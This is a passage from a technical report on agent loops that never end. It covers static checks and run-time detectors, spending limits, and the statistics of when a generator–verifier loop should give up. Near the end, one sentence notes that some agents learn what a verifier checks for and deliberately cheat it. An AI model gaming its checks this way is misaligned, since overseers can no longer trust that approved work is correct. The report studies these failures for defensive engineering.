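Conversely, many stuck loops have a limit and therefore pass IAL-Scan's check. Hou and colleagues exclude cases where only the meaning of the text shows that the agents are making no progress. With a limit of a hundred rounds, IAL-Scan would probably not report the billing agent, which would waste all hundred, or the critic that finds a new fault in every draft of the outage notice, which could do the same.

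The sample also includes only public Python projects that have at least one GitHub star and were built with one of eight frameworks. It excludes programs in other languages and companies' private systems, either of which could have a higher or lower rate.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from 2023 to 2026, using the public issue pages of 21 frameworks and related projects. Like the published incidents, these cases can't show how often overruns happen, and Khan declines to estimate a rate.

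### A loop that carries its own count

Instead of searching for missing limits, one can design a language in which every loop must have one. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, does this with a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language in which every program is a function and every function has a declared kind of input and output. A loop in this language carries the number of rounds it has left:

$$\mathrm{fix}_0\; e\; v \rightarrow v, \qquad \mathrm{fix}_n\; e\; v \rightarrow e\,(\lambda x.\,\mathrm{fix}_{n-1}\; e\; x)\; v.$$

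Here $v$ is the current work and $e$ is the code for one round. That code receives the work and a function that starts another round with the count lowered by one. When the count reaches zero, the loop returns the current work.

Liu proves that such a loop ends after at most $n$ rounds, even if the agent never decides to stop. The proof assumes that every call to a model or tool returns, which Liu acknowledges may not hold for real services.

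The limit of $n$ rounds also depends on each round starting at most one more. The proof assumes this, but the typing rule for loops does not enforce it. If each round called the loop twice, the program would be well typed and would still end, but it could take as many as $2^n - 1$ rounds, which is more than a million for $n = 20$. The condition matters for agents that delegate, because one round of work can start several others.

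A second theorem bounds the cost at $n$ times the price of the most expensive call. In Liu's example, 20 rounds at one cent each cost at most 20 cents. This bound counts one paid call per round, but a generator–verifier round needs at least two if the verifier is also a model. The bound also requires a known maximum price per call, even though the message history usually grows.

When the count reaches zero, the loop returns its current draft without any sign that the verifier rejected it. Unless the surrounding program checks for this, a draft that failed twenty times will look the same as one that passed.

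Liu also derived checks for ordinary configuration files, because most developers won't rewrite their agents in a new calculus. One check reports any multi-agent chat that has no limit on turns or rounds and no message that ends it. Another looks for single agents that have no way to finish. Of 835 configurations from GitHub, 88 had neither a tool for ending the run nor a substitute that the checker recognised.

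Configuration files often describe only part of a system, because developers define the rest in code. Liu manually examined 50 errors reported by the checks and found that 27 were real, a precision of 54%. Reading the accompanying Python code as well removed 22 of the 23 false alarms and raised precision to 96%. Precision reached 100% in a larger sample of 175, but Liu judged many of those cases from knowledge of the framework and did not inspect each file.

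These figures give little information about the check for chats. The 50 errors all concerned missing instructions, missing models or step limits. Liu also planted 42 faults in working configurations. The checker found them all, but none involved a chat without a stopping rule.

The check is also more lenient than IAL-Scan because it accepts a chat that ends when one agent writes APPROVED, even though nothing forces the agent to write it.

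### A budget that agents cannot copy

A spending limit that covers the whole loop can still fail if several agents spend at once. Suppose an orchestrator has $10 left and asks two agents to work in parallel. Each checks the balance, sees $10 and starts a job costing $8. Both checks were correct, but the two jobs together cost $16, which is $6 more than the orchestrator had.

Khan found this kind of error in 11 of his cases and wrote a budget library in Rust that prevents it. Rust can give a value a single owner, so that a program can hand the value over or divide it but not duplicate it. If the orchestrator gives its budget to one agent and then tries to give the same budget to another, the program doesn't compile, so the developer has to split the $10 first.

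The compiler protects only the bookkeeping. The program checks the spending limit with ordinary arithmetic before each call, using an estimate of the call's cost. In Khan's tests, a careless version of the parallel design exceeded its limit in all 30 runs. His library never did, and neither did a Python counter with proper locking, but the library also prevents the careless version from running.

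None of the 21 frameworks and projects in Khan's catalogue uses Rust, so most developers would have to rewrite their agents to adopt the library. Khan also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover. For those models, he recommends relying first on the provider's own controls.

### A path to the exit

*Agentproof*, by Melwin Xavier and colleagues, examines the layout of a workflow. The tool extracts a graph of steps from a project in one of four frameworks and runs six checks on it. The one that concerns endless loops works backwards from the exits to find every step from which some exit is reachable. With $v_0$ as the starting step and $V_f$ as the set of exits, the condition is

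$$\mathrm{Reach}(v_0) \subseteq \mathrm{RevReach}(V_f).$$

The program must be able to reach an exit from every step it can get to. The researchers call a step that fails this test a livelock. They prove that if the check passes, a path to an exit exists from every reachable step, but not that the program will take it.

The billing agent passes because its graph has an arrow from Check to Accepted. The tool cannot detect that the two rounding tests prevent the agent from ever following that arrow. It does catch cruder mistakes, such as a brainstorming workflow in which the agents took turns in a circle with no arrow leading out.

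The researchers wrote that workflow and 17 others to test the tool, and deliberately included known kinds of mistakes. Five of the 18 had a defect in their layout, and ten had no step for a human. These counts don't show how common such problems are in real projects.

The methods differ on three versions of a chat between a generator and a verifier. Based on their published rules, the methods should give the following results, provided the framework adds no limit of its own and the extracted graph shows every exit.

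| How the chat can end | IAL-Scan | Liu's check for chats | Agentproof's exit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no stopping rule | reports a fault | reports a fault | reports a fault |
| The verifier writes APPROVED | reports a fault | passes | passes |
| The program stops it after ten turns and records a failure | passes | passes | passes |

The third version always ends but never notifies anyone. Xavier and colleagues have a separate check for human involvement. Its basic form requires only that the workflow contain a human step somewhere. A stricter form removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether the program can still reach a sensitive tool, such as one that deletes an account. If it can't, every path to that tool goes through a person.

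That protects against unapproved actions but doesn't help with a stuck case, because a loop that never reaches the sensitive tool satisfies the rule without any person seeing it. The checker also has to recognise the human steps. In LangGraph projects it looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so it would miss a step called "manager approval" and presumably count a model step called "humanize text".

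Another guarantee no longer holds if the program changes its own workflow while running, for example by adding agents, so Agentproof would have to check the new graph. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* lets a model write a workflow during a run but passes it through a parser and validator before it runs.

Developers can also give Agentproof a rule with a deadline, such as requiring a human step within thirty steps of a rejection. The tool then follows every path through the graph and reports any that breaks the rule. However, it ignores the conditions on the arrows, including a counter that ends the loop after ten rounds. A loop that correctly hands the case to a human after the tenth rejection would therefore fail the check, as would a loop that never does.

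A developer could probably avoid this false alarm by drawing each of the ten rounds separately, with a human step after the last one, so that the handover is part of the layout the tool checks. At three steps per round, the graph would have about thirty steps, and Agentproof's layout checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000.

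## How well do run-time detectors recognise a stuck loop?

A run-time detector checks a running agent's record for signs of a stuck loop, so that the program can step in before the loop wastes every round its limit allows. The detector can't prove that a language model will never escape the loop, so its value depends on how many stuck loops it finds and how many healthy ones it interrupts. Developers have published many detection rules but have rarely reported either number.

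### Identical calls

The simplest sign is a repeated tool call. In *DeLoop* (2026), a step counts as a repeat if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received the same result. With $a_t$ as the call at step $t$, $o_t$ as its result and $\kappa$ as a function that removes differences in formatting, each step has the signature

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t),$$

and a run contains a loop if any signature occurs twice. In one example, an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B had to find servers on a grid and mark each one as visited. It issued the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so the search kept returning the same coordinates.

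Comparing results as well as calls prevents a false alarm when an agent checks on a build and gets a new status each time. But it can also hide a real loop. Many test programs print their running time, so two runs of the same failing test rarely produce identical output, and $\kappa$ cleans up only the call, not the output.

Most working tools count a repeat only if it directly follows the previous one. Examples are *LoopDetector* in the multi-agent framework AG2, *Agent Stuck Detector* in the coding agent OpenHands, and OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection*, which covers programs that reach models through its service. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used a similar rule in all its experiments. This report takes the threshold for Gemini CLI, Google's terminal coding agent, from comments in the code of Koda, an agent that copies Gemini CLI's approach.

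| Tool | What must repeat | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Tool and arguments | Warning at 3 |
| OpenHands | Action and result | 4, or 3 if the result is an error |
| Gemini CLI, according to Koda | Tool and arguments | 5 |
| *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* | Tool and arguments, byte for byte | Reminder at 5, end of run at 8 if every call fails the same way |
| OpenRouter | Tool and arguments | Record at 2, block at 3, stop at 6 |

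Koda's developers also write that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and rely on the model instead. By default, Gemini CLI has its loop detector on and no limit on the number of turns, so the detector may be the only thing that ends a stuck session.

Detectors that require an exact match can easily miss a stuck loop. In the harness study, any change to the arguments resets the repeat count. This avoids flagging an agent that is reading a long file page by page, but it also misses one that adds a space to a command that keeps failing. OpenHands ignores timestamps and ID numbers but compares the agent's stated reasoning along with each action, so it would seem to miss an agent that repeats a command with a reworded explanation.

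Gemini CLI also checks the model's text. As Google (2025) explains in its code comments, the program cuts the output into fixed-size chunks and reports a loop if the same chunk recurs often within a short distance. It skips code blocks, because code often repeats for good reasons.

Agents do sometimes repeat exactly the same call. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found three or more identical calls in a row in 12.4% of one model's samples. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. The program's existing iteration limits were too coarse to catch this, so its developers added a detector that responds within three repetitions and asks the user whether to allow the call.

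There is much less evidence on accuracy. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses with open models, has a detector for repeated calls. In six sessions, the detector fired 14 times, and its reminder ended the repetition 12 times. This suggests that the model could escape most of the loops the detector found, but there is no count of the loops the detector missed.

### Alternating calls

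An agent that switches between two actions never makes the same call twice in a row. OpenHands has a separate rule for this, which fires when two different action-result pairs alternate for at least six cycles. The *Loop detection* in OpenClaw, another agent program, also covers alternation, but that detector is off by default. According to OpenClaw's changelog, it warns at a count of 10 and blocks the calls at a count of 20 if they make no progress. A general cut-off applies after 30 repeats without progress.

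One of OpenClaw's checks is on by default. It starts after the program shortens the agent's history, which can make the agent repeat itself, and ends the run if the agent soon repeats a call with the same arguments and gets the same result.

Two-step rules don't cover longer patterns. The coding agent whose input held only its last three attempts could repeat a pattern of four. To catch it, a detector would have to check whether

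$$x_t = x_{t-p}$$

holds over several steps for some period $p$, and include $p = 4$. Checking more periods costs little computing time, but it also gives ordinary work more chances to match by accident.

### Repeated states of the work

A detector can also track changes to files. LoopGuard, a monitoring tool for coding agents, raises an alarm if an agent uses tokens for ten minutes without modifying a file. This would catch an agent that endlessly reads and plans, but it would also flag one that is waiting for a slow test suite. It never flags an agent that keeps changing files, even if the changes are useless.

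LoopGuard also has a rule for spending above $2 a minute. The accounting agent that spent about $830 a minute would have exceeded that threshold almost immediately, but so would many healthy teams of agents working in parallel.

A more direct check is to compute a fingerprint of all the files after each round and compare it with every earlier one. For the billing agent, the fingerprint after round 3 matches the one after round 1. Unlike the rules for alternating calls, this comparison works for a pattern of any length and isn't affected by how the agent words its commands. It can still raise false alarms, because a good programmer sometimes restores an old version after a failed experiment. Requiring the verdict to match as well would remove some of them, but an agent that restores a broken version will get the same verdict again.

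LoopGuard's published rules don't include this comparison, although it would take little code to add.

### Similarity of meaning

None of these checks helps when every draft is new but says much the same thing. The simplest measure of similarity counts shared words. For two texts with sets of words $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* called an agent's reasoning stagnant if this value was above 0.75 for two consecutive steps. One model kept restating that it was giving up, but didn't stop.

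An embedding goes further than shared words by turning a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, used embeddings to decide when a writer agent and a critic agent should stop revising an answer. If $e_t$ is the embedding of draft $t$, the distance from the previous draft is

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}),$$

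and the loop stops when $d_t$ is below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. One question asked whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The distances in rounds 2, 3 and 4 were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after round 4. By then the answer to a yes-or-no question had grown from 16 words to 162.

Shrivastava generated six rounds for each of 60 test questions, then worked out where each stopping rule would have ended the same run. Quality, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.670 after six rounds.

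| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small distance for two rounds | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always after one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Distance, approval or no gain in a judge's score | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |

The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, although the sample was too small to rule out a loss of 0.02. Adding a judge made the loop stop sooner but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because the judge was called in every round.

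A fixed limit of three rounds saved more than the distance rule, at similar quality. The first drafts scored at least as well as the sixth, so almost any way of stopping early would have looked good on these questions. The test therefore can't show whether the distance rule detects when a useful loop stops being useful.

Every run used all six rounds under the rule that waited for the critic's approval. This is the closest the experiment comes to endless rejection, but the cause is uncertain. The program recognised approval only if the critic's reply began with APPROVED, so the critic may have rejected every draft or worded its approval differently. Shrivastava used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, as writer, critic and judge, and a stronger critic might behave differently.

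### A measured detector from IBM

*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) gives the most informative accuracy figures. The IBM team built a stock-market assistant in which a supervisor agent directs a search agent and a stock agent. They gave it 525 questions under each of three system prompts, making 1,575 runs, and labelled 57 runs as containing a bad cycle because the run hit the framework's step limit or an agent regenerated information it already had.

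Their combined method has two stages. The first lists every sequence of at least three consecutive steps and counts how often each one occurs in the run. With $\mu$ as the average count and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation, it flags a sequence $S$ if its count $w(S)$ is unusually high:

$$w(S) > \mu + 0.5\,\sigma.$$

The second stage compares the outputs of related steps in the flagged runs and confirms the alarm if the embeddings of two outputs have a cosine similarity above 0.83.

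This method had a recall of 0.86, meaning that it found 86% of the bad cycles, and a precision of 0.62, meaning that 62% of its alarms were right. It therefore found about 49 of the 57 bad cycles and missed 8. Since $49/0.62 \approx 79$, it raised about 79 alarms, of which about 30 were false. George and colleagues combine the two rates into a single score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

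| Method | Bad cycles found, of 57 | False alarms | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of links in the call graph | 25 | 525 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of outputs | 52 | 267 | 0.28 |
| Repeated call sequences | 50 | about 114 | 0.45 |
| Call sequences, then similarity | about 49 | about 30 | 0.72 |

The paper's abstract compares the combined score of 0.72 with a "structural" score of 0.08, which comes from counting links in the call graph. The first stage uses a different method, call-sequence analysis, which scored 0.45 on its own. Adding the second stage, a similarity check, removed about 84 false alarms and lost perhaps one real cycle, so similarity was far more useful for checking alarms than for raising them. Similarity alone often failed to distinguish price data for different companies, because long tables of numbers have similar embeddings even when the numbers differ.

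Accuracy, the share of all runs classified correctly, was 98%, but a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 96% because bad cycles were so rare. If they were rarer still, most alarms would be false. For example, if one run in a thousand were stuck and the combined method kept the same error rates, then in 10,000 runs it would find about nine of the ten stuck ones and raise almost 200 false alarms.

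Results are likely to be worse elsewhere, because the runs all came from one application and George and colleagues report the best thresholds they found on those same runs, apparently without a separate test set. They also analysed finished runs, so the figures don't show how soon a detector would raise an alarm. Some of the 57 runs had already hit a step limit, which would have ended them without any detector.

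### A model asked about progress

A detector can also use another model to judge from part of the record whether the agent is making progress. Gemini CLI does this in long sessions. Its settings assign a fast model, Gemini 3 Flash, to the first check and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to a second opinion.

The early version raised false alarms on legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced this partly to missing context. The checking model received only recent turns, without the user's request that would show the repetition was intended. Its instructions also didn't call for comparing arguments, so edits to different files looked alike. A change merged in March 2026 added the request and rewrote the instructions. It also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and increased the default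 interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. There are no figures on how much the change helped.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has had similar false alarms. In the forum thread *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a user whose session had ended with a looping error was told that detection "can sometimes trigger incorrectly" during long tasks with many changes.

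*TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for controlling the cost of coding agents, calls the model only after a simpler rule has flagged the run. The model receives a digest of the last 24 actions, which includes commands, the names of edited files and shortened errors, but no file contents or task description. It is told to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. This design should reduce false alarms and the cost of checking, but the model cannot catch a loop that the simpler rule misses.

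### Debates that have become stable

In a debate, a detector can look at whether the agents' answers are still changing. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for checking batches of goods without inspecting more items than necessary. After each round, a judge model gives a score $s_i$ for how far the agents agree. Wald's test adds up the evidence for one hypothesis, here roughly that the agents have reached consensus, against another, that they haven't:

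$$\Lambda_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{p_1(s_i)}{p_0(s_i)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the score under each hypothesis. The test stops when $\Lambda_t$ crosses an upper or a lower boundary, so clear cases end earlier than unclear ones. The usual limits on its error rates assume that the scores are independent, which is doubtful when each round of a debate responds to the one before. Even if the test works perfectly, it measures only agreement, and the judge's role explicitly excludes deciding what is true.

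Agents can agree on a wrong answer and then have no reason to change it. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 multiple-choice questions. By the end of four rounds, they had settled unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). The rate was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. A rule that waits for stable answers would have treated these debates as finished.

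Agents can also keep disagreeing while the vote record looks stable. Two agents produce the same split in every round if they refuse to change their verdicts or if they swap answers each round. A rule that compares only the share of votes for each answer would therefore treat the swapping, which is a livelock, as stable.

Wang and colleagues instead test whether the agents leave room for another answer. They average the probabilities that the agents give to each answer $y$ to a question $x$, then keep every answer above a cut-off:

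$$C(x) = \{\,y : P(y \mid x) \geq 1 - \hat{q}\,\}.$$

They set $\hat{q}$ using questions with known answers, so that the set $C(x)$ contains the correct answer for about 95% of similar questions. If only one answer remains in the set, the program accepts it, and if several remain, a person decides. After the last round, this method flagged about 480 of the 586 unanimous wrong answers, including those on which the agents had agreed from the start, but it also flagged about 1,095 of the 3,434 unanimous correct answers, so most of the flagged agreements were right. In law, the cut-off was so low that any answer with an average probability of at least 0.3% stayed in the set, and almost seven of the ten options remained on average.

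A simple rule that flagged any leading answer with an average probability below 95% did nearly as well. It caught 79% of the wrong agreements, compared with the other rule's 82%, and flagged slightly fewer correct ones. Both rules need a fixed list of possible answers, which a debate over a draft or a design doesn't have.

### The detectors on two stuck loops

The billing loop and the outage notice loop, in which the verifier keeps finding new faults, are useful tests because neither can end properly unless the checks change. In the table, each billing round is an edit followed by a separate test run, and each notice round includes a small edit. The results are worked out from the detectors' published rules, not from trials.

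| Detector | Billing agent | New objection every round |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls in a row | Misses it, because edits and test runs take turns | Misses it, because every draft differs |
| OpenHands' rule for alternation | Misses it, because the pattern has four steps | Misses it |
| Fingerprint of the files | Finds it in round 3 | Misses it, because no draft recurs |
| Shrivastava's distance rule | Probably finds it in round 3 | Probably finds it within a few rounds |
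| George and colleagues' combined method | Probably finds it | Probably finds it |
| Model asked about progress | Uncertain | Probably misses it |

OpenHands' rule could detect the billing loop if the tests ran automatically after each edit, because each round would then be a single step. The agent would also have to explain its edits in the same words each time. Since a cycle takes two rounds, the alarm would come after about twelve rounds.

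The distance rule detects the billing agent's loop only because two versions of a program that differ in one rounding instruction have almost the same embedding. It would also stop an agent that was fixing one of ten small bugs in each round, but it would miss the agent trying to prove that $n^2+n+41$ is always prime, which submits a substantially different argument every time. George and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because any healthy loop that revises a long document also repeats the same steps and produces similar outputs.

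When the detector is a model, the result depends on its instructions. *TokenEconomizer*'s prompt lists "changing failures" as a sign of progress, and the billing agent's failing test changes in every round. But 24 actions cover twelve rounds, which should be enough for a capable model to detect that the same two failures keep returning. The outage notice loop is harder to detect because the generator resolves every objection, and Gemini CLI's revised instructions count incremental edits as normal work. To classify that loop as stuck, the model would have to judge that the notice was already good enough, which is the verifier's job.

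A detector may also lose its count between rounds. OpenHands examines only the events since the last user message, and a test in aishaneeshah's *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback* confirms that Gemini CLI resets its detector for each new prompt. If the control program sends each rejection to the generator as a new user message, these detectors restart every round and can catch repetition within one attempt, but not a series of failed attempts. Like a limit, a detector has to cover the whole path that repeats, so it belongs in the control program and not inside either agent.

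It could also compare the verifier's objections with the history of the draft. In round 2, the verifier called the notice's opening sentence too long, though it had not objected to the same sentence in round 1. A growing number of such late objections would suggest that the verifier is changing its standard. None of the other detectors collects this evidence, though it wouldn't be proof, because a careful reviewer can miss a real error on the first reading.

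## After how many rejections should the loop give up?

Counting rejections is the simplest way to judge whether a loop is stuck. It needs no fingerprints or embeddings, and it works even when every draft is new. The limit is hard to choose, though, because five rejections in a row are a bad sign for a spelling correction but normal for a hard proof.

### If every round has the same chance

Suppose each round ends in acceptance with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before. The loop uses one round, and with probability $1-p$ it is then back where it started. The expected number of rounds $E$ therefore satisfies

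$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \quad \text{so} \quad E = \frac{1}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.4$, the loop takes 2.5 rounds on average.

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply this reasoning to a pipeline that produces formally verified code. The work has to pass four stages in order: a model writes the code, the code compiles, the system finds loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), and a solver completes the proof. In each round, the current stage succeeds with probability $\delta$ or has to be tried again. Each stage takes $1/\delta$ rounds on average, so the whole pipeline takes

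$$4 \times \frac{1}{\delta} = \frac{4}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.4$, that is ten rounds. (One passage of the paper gives $4/\delta - 3$ instead, or seven rounds, which its own simulations contradict.)

Ten is only an average, and a limit of ten would cut off many runs that were about to finish. A run is still unfinished after $k$ rounds if it has had fewer than four successes, which has probability

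$$\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{k}{j}\,\delta^{j}(1-\delta)^{k-j}.$$

For $\delta = 0.4$, 38% of runs are still unfinished after $k = 10$ rounds. Dantas and colleagues offer a simpler formula for setting timeouts, a constant times $(1-\delta)^k$, but it gives about 6% because it leaves out the many ways the successes can fall among the rounds. A developer who used it to choose a timeout that only 1% of runs exceed would pick 14 rounds instead of the correct 22, and would cut off 12% of runs.

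The paper's main claim is that, for any $\delta$ above zero, the work eventually passes all four stages with probability 1. This follows from the model's assumptions that $\delta$ is fixed and positive and that there is no failure state, so a run can end only in success. The theorem doesn't cover the billing agent, because its chance of passing honestly is zero.

Dantas and colleagues report that all 90,000 of their trials reached verification, and they conclude that such systems will virtually always converge in production. But each trial only added up four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a language model. The whole set took about a tenth of a second to compute. The trials confirm the arithmetic, with an average of 10.058 rounds at $\delta = 0.4$, but provide no evidence about how agents behave. The researchers acknowledge that $\delta$ may drift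 during a real run, and they leave tests with real models to future work.

Their suggested values for $\delta$ are also a problem because they come from published success rates, such as 54.3% for GPT-4's first attempts at repairing security flaws. A rate like that could mean that every flaw has a 54% chance of repair in each round, so a few retries would fix nearly all of them. It could also mean that the model always repairs 54% of the flaws and never repairs the rest, so no number of retries would help.

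### The chance that the task is impossible

To allow for the second possibility, let $q$ be the probability, before the first round, that no attempt can pass. An impossible task always produces $n$ rejections in $n$ rounds, while a solvable one does so with probability $(1-p)^n$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task is impossible after $n$ rejections is

$$\pi_n = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-p)^n}.$$

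The chance that the next round passes is then $p(1-\pi_n)$. With $q = 10\%$ and $p = 0.4$, the numbers develop as follows.

| Rejections so far | Probability that the task is impossible | Chance that the next round passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% |
| 2 | 24% | 31% |
| 5 | 59% | 16% |
| 8 | 87% | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 2% |

This gives a stopping rule. Suppose another round costs $c$, and the time of the person who would deal with the case costs $H$. Escalating now costs $H$. Another round costs $c$ and saves $H$ if it passes, so it is worth running as long as

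$$p\,(1-\pi_n)\,H > c.$$

The left side shrinks with every rejection, so once a round isn't worth its price, later rounds won't be either. The next table shows when to escalate if $p = 0.4$ and the person's time costs $20.

| Cost of a round | Escalate after, if $q$ = 10% | if $q$ = 30% | if $q$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 10 rejections | 7 | 6 |
| $2 | 7 rejections | 4 | 3 |
| $5 | 4 rejections | 1 | 0 |

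A zero means the case should go straight to a person. The cost of a round should include the cost of delay, which may exceed the price of the tokens. Cheap rounds justify only a slightly higher limit. Even at five cents a round, with $q = 10\%$, the loop should give up after 15 rejections.

The rule depends heavily on $p$. The verifier in QED, the system for open mathematical problems, accepted about 8% of candidate proofs. With $p = 0.08$, five rejections raise the probability that the task is impossible from 10% to only 14%, and it takes about 30 to reach 58%. On tasks this hard, a limit of five would mostly stop work that could have succeeded.

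The other input, $q$, may be well above 10% if a model also wrote the verifier. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran them on solutions known to be valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid solutions. In the records the researchers analysed in detail, about nine in ten false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task.

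GPT-6-astra wrote one of these programs for a bank's customer-service task. The program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up. A generator paired with it could have kept trying forever. Since GPT-6-astra's programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions overall, perhaps three in ten of its tasks would be impossible in this way, as in the middle column of the table. Yin and colleagues suggest testing whether the verifier accepts a correct solution. A developer can do that before the loop starts, which is less wasteful than lowering the limit.

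### Wrong work that passes eventually

So far, an impossible task has only wasted rounds. But verifiers also make mistakes in the other direction, and every round gives them another opportunity. If the verifier wrongly accepts bad work with probability $f$, it approves an impossible task within $n$ rounds with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 2\%$, the chance of at least one false approval is 10% within 5 rounds, 18% within 10 and 87% within 100. The theorem-proving pair asked to prove that $n^2+n+41$ is always prime could therefore finish with an approved proof of a false claim, which the log would show as a success after many rounds.

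A false acceptance rate of 2% is also optimistic for many verifiers. In Yin and colleagues' study, the checking programs accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of the invalid solutions designed to fool them, depending on which model wrote the programs. The rate was above 2% for 18 of the 19 models. Those averages include programs that rejected everything and so never accepted an invalid solution.

Solvable tasks carry the same risk if they are hard enough. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give an exact result for independent attempts. Let $a$ be the probability that an attempt is correct and accepted, and $b$ the probability that it is wrong and accepted. Then the loop needs $1/(a+b)$ attempts on average, and the accepted work is wrong with probability

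$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If a verifier accepts all correct work and 2% of wrong work, and 40% of attempts are correct, about 3% of accepted work is wrong. If only 1% of attempts are correct, the loop takes 34 attempts on average and ends by accepting wrong work two times out of three.

A late approval therefore deserves less trust than an early one. In the example with 10% impossible tasks and $p = 0.4$, an approval is wrong 3% of the time in round 1, 7% in round 5, 37% in round 10, and 88% in round 15, because nearly all the solvable tasks have left the loop by then. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in real mathematical answers. When human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had passed, the first pass was wrong more often for problems that had needed more attempts to get one.

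This problem became prominent in research on repeated sampling, where a model produces many independent answers and a verifier picks one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the appeal of regenerating answers "indefinitely" until one is correct, and argues that false acceptance undermines it when the verifier is a set of unit tests or a model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate after $N$ samples, when the program submits a random one of the accepted answers:

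$$S_N = \frac{a}{a+b}\left(1-(1-a-b)^N\right).$$

The second factor approaches 1 as $N$ grows, but the first doesn't change. More sampling makes the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right.

A better generator can raise the false-acceptance rate. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a stricter later version. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models presumably make subtler mistakes, which a fixed set of tests is less likely to catch. A developer who replaces the generator should measure the false-acceptance rate again, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

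A false acceptance can also affect later cases. According to *NOVA* (2026), if a system stores approved work and generates new work from it, a fixed rate of false acceptance can let invalid results accumulate faster than new genuine ones, and the model may then reproduce the errors.

### Attempts are not independent

All these formulas treat attempts as independent, with a known chance of success. Iyengar shows that this can greatly overestimate how often retries succeed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, in 27% of its attempts. If every problem had that chance in every attempt, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Using each problem's own solve rate lowers the estimate to 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

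Further attempts also tend to repeat the same idea. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's solutions to competition problems by similarity of meaning. On average, two samples contained about 1.2 different lines of reasoning, and 32 contained only about 2.5.

Switching to another model has limited benefit because models fail on many of the same problems. When Iyengar combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B, the gain was 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent. Of the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 agent systems that had submitted results.

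Verifiers, too, can miss the same errors. A third of the wrong answers in one set of math problems got past at least six of eight judge models. On those problems, taking the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of relying on one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter. A developer therefore has to measure whether extra checks help or hurt.

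Correlation also changes the 87% figure for false acceptance. Suppose the verifier accepts any answer on one task in fifty and never errs on the others. Its average error rate is still 2%, but the risk of false acceptance also stays at 2%, even after a hundred rounds. Differences between tasks always make the true figure lower than the formula's. Feedback can raise it again, because the generator learns something from each rejection about what the verifier looks for, and some agents deliberately use this to cheat the check.

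An average error rate can still predict next month's bill quite well, even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular case is stuck. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps and found that its error rate varied so sharply between steps that a single rate didn't describe the data. Yet a forecast based on the average error of 4.9% per step was close for whole chains. It put the success rate at 45%, and 51 of 100 chains succeeded.

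### What later rounds add

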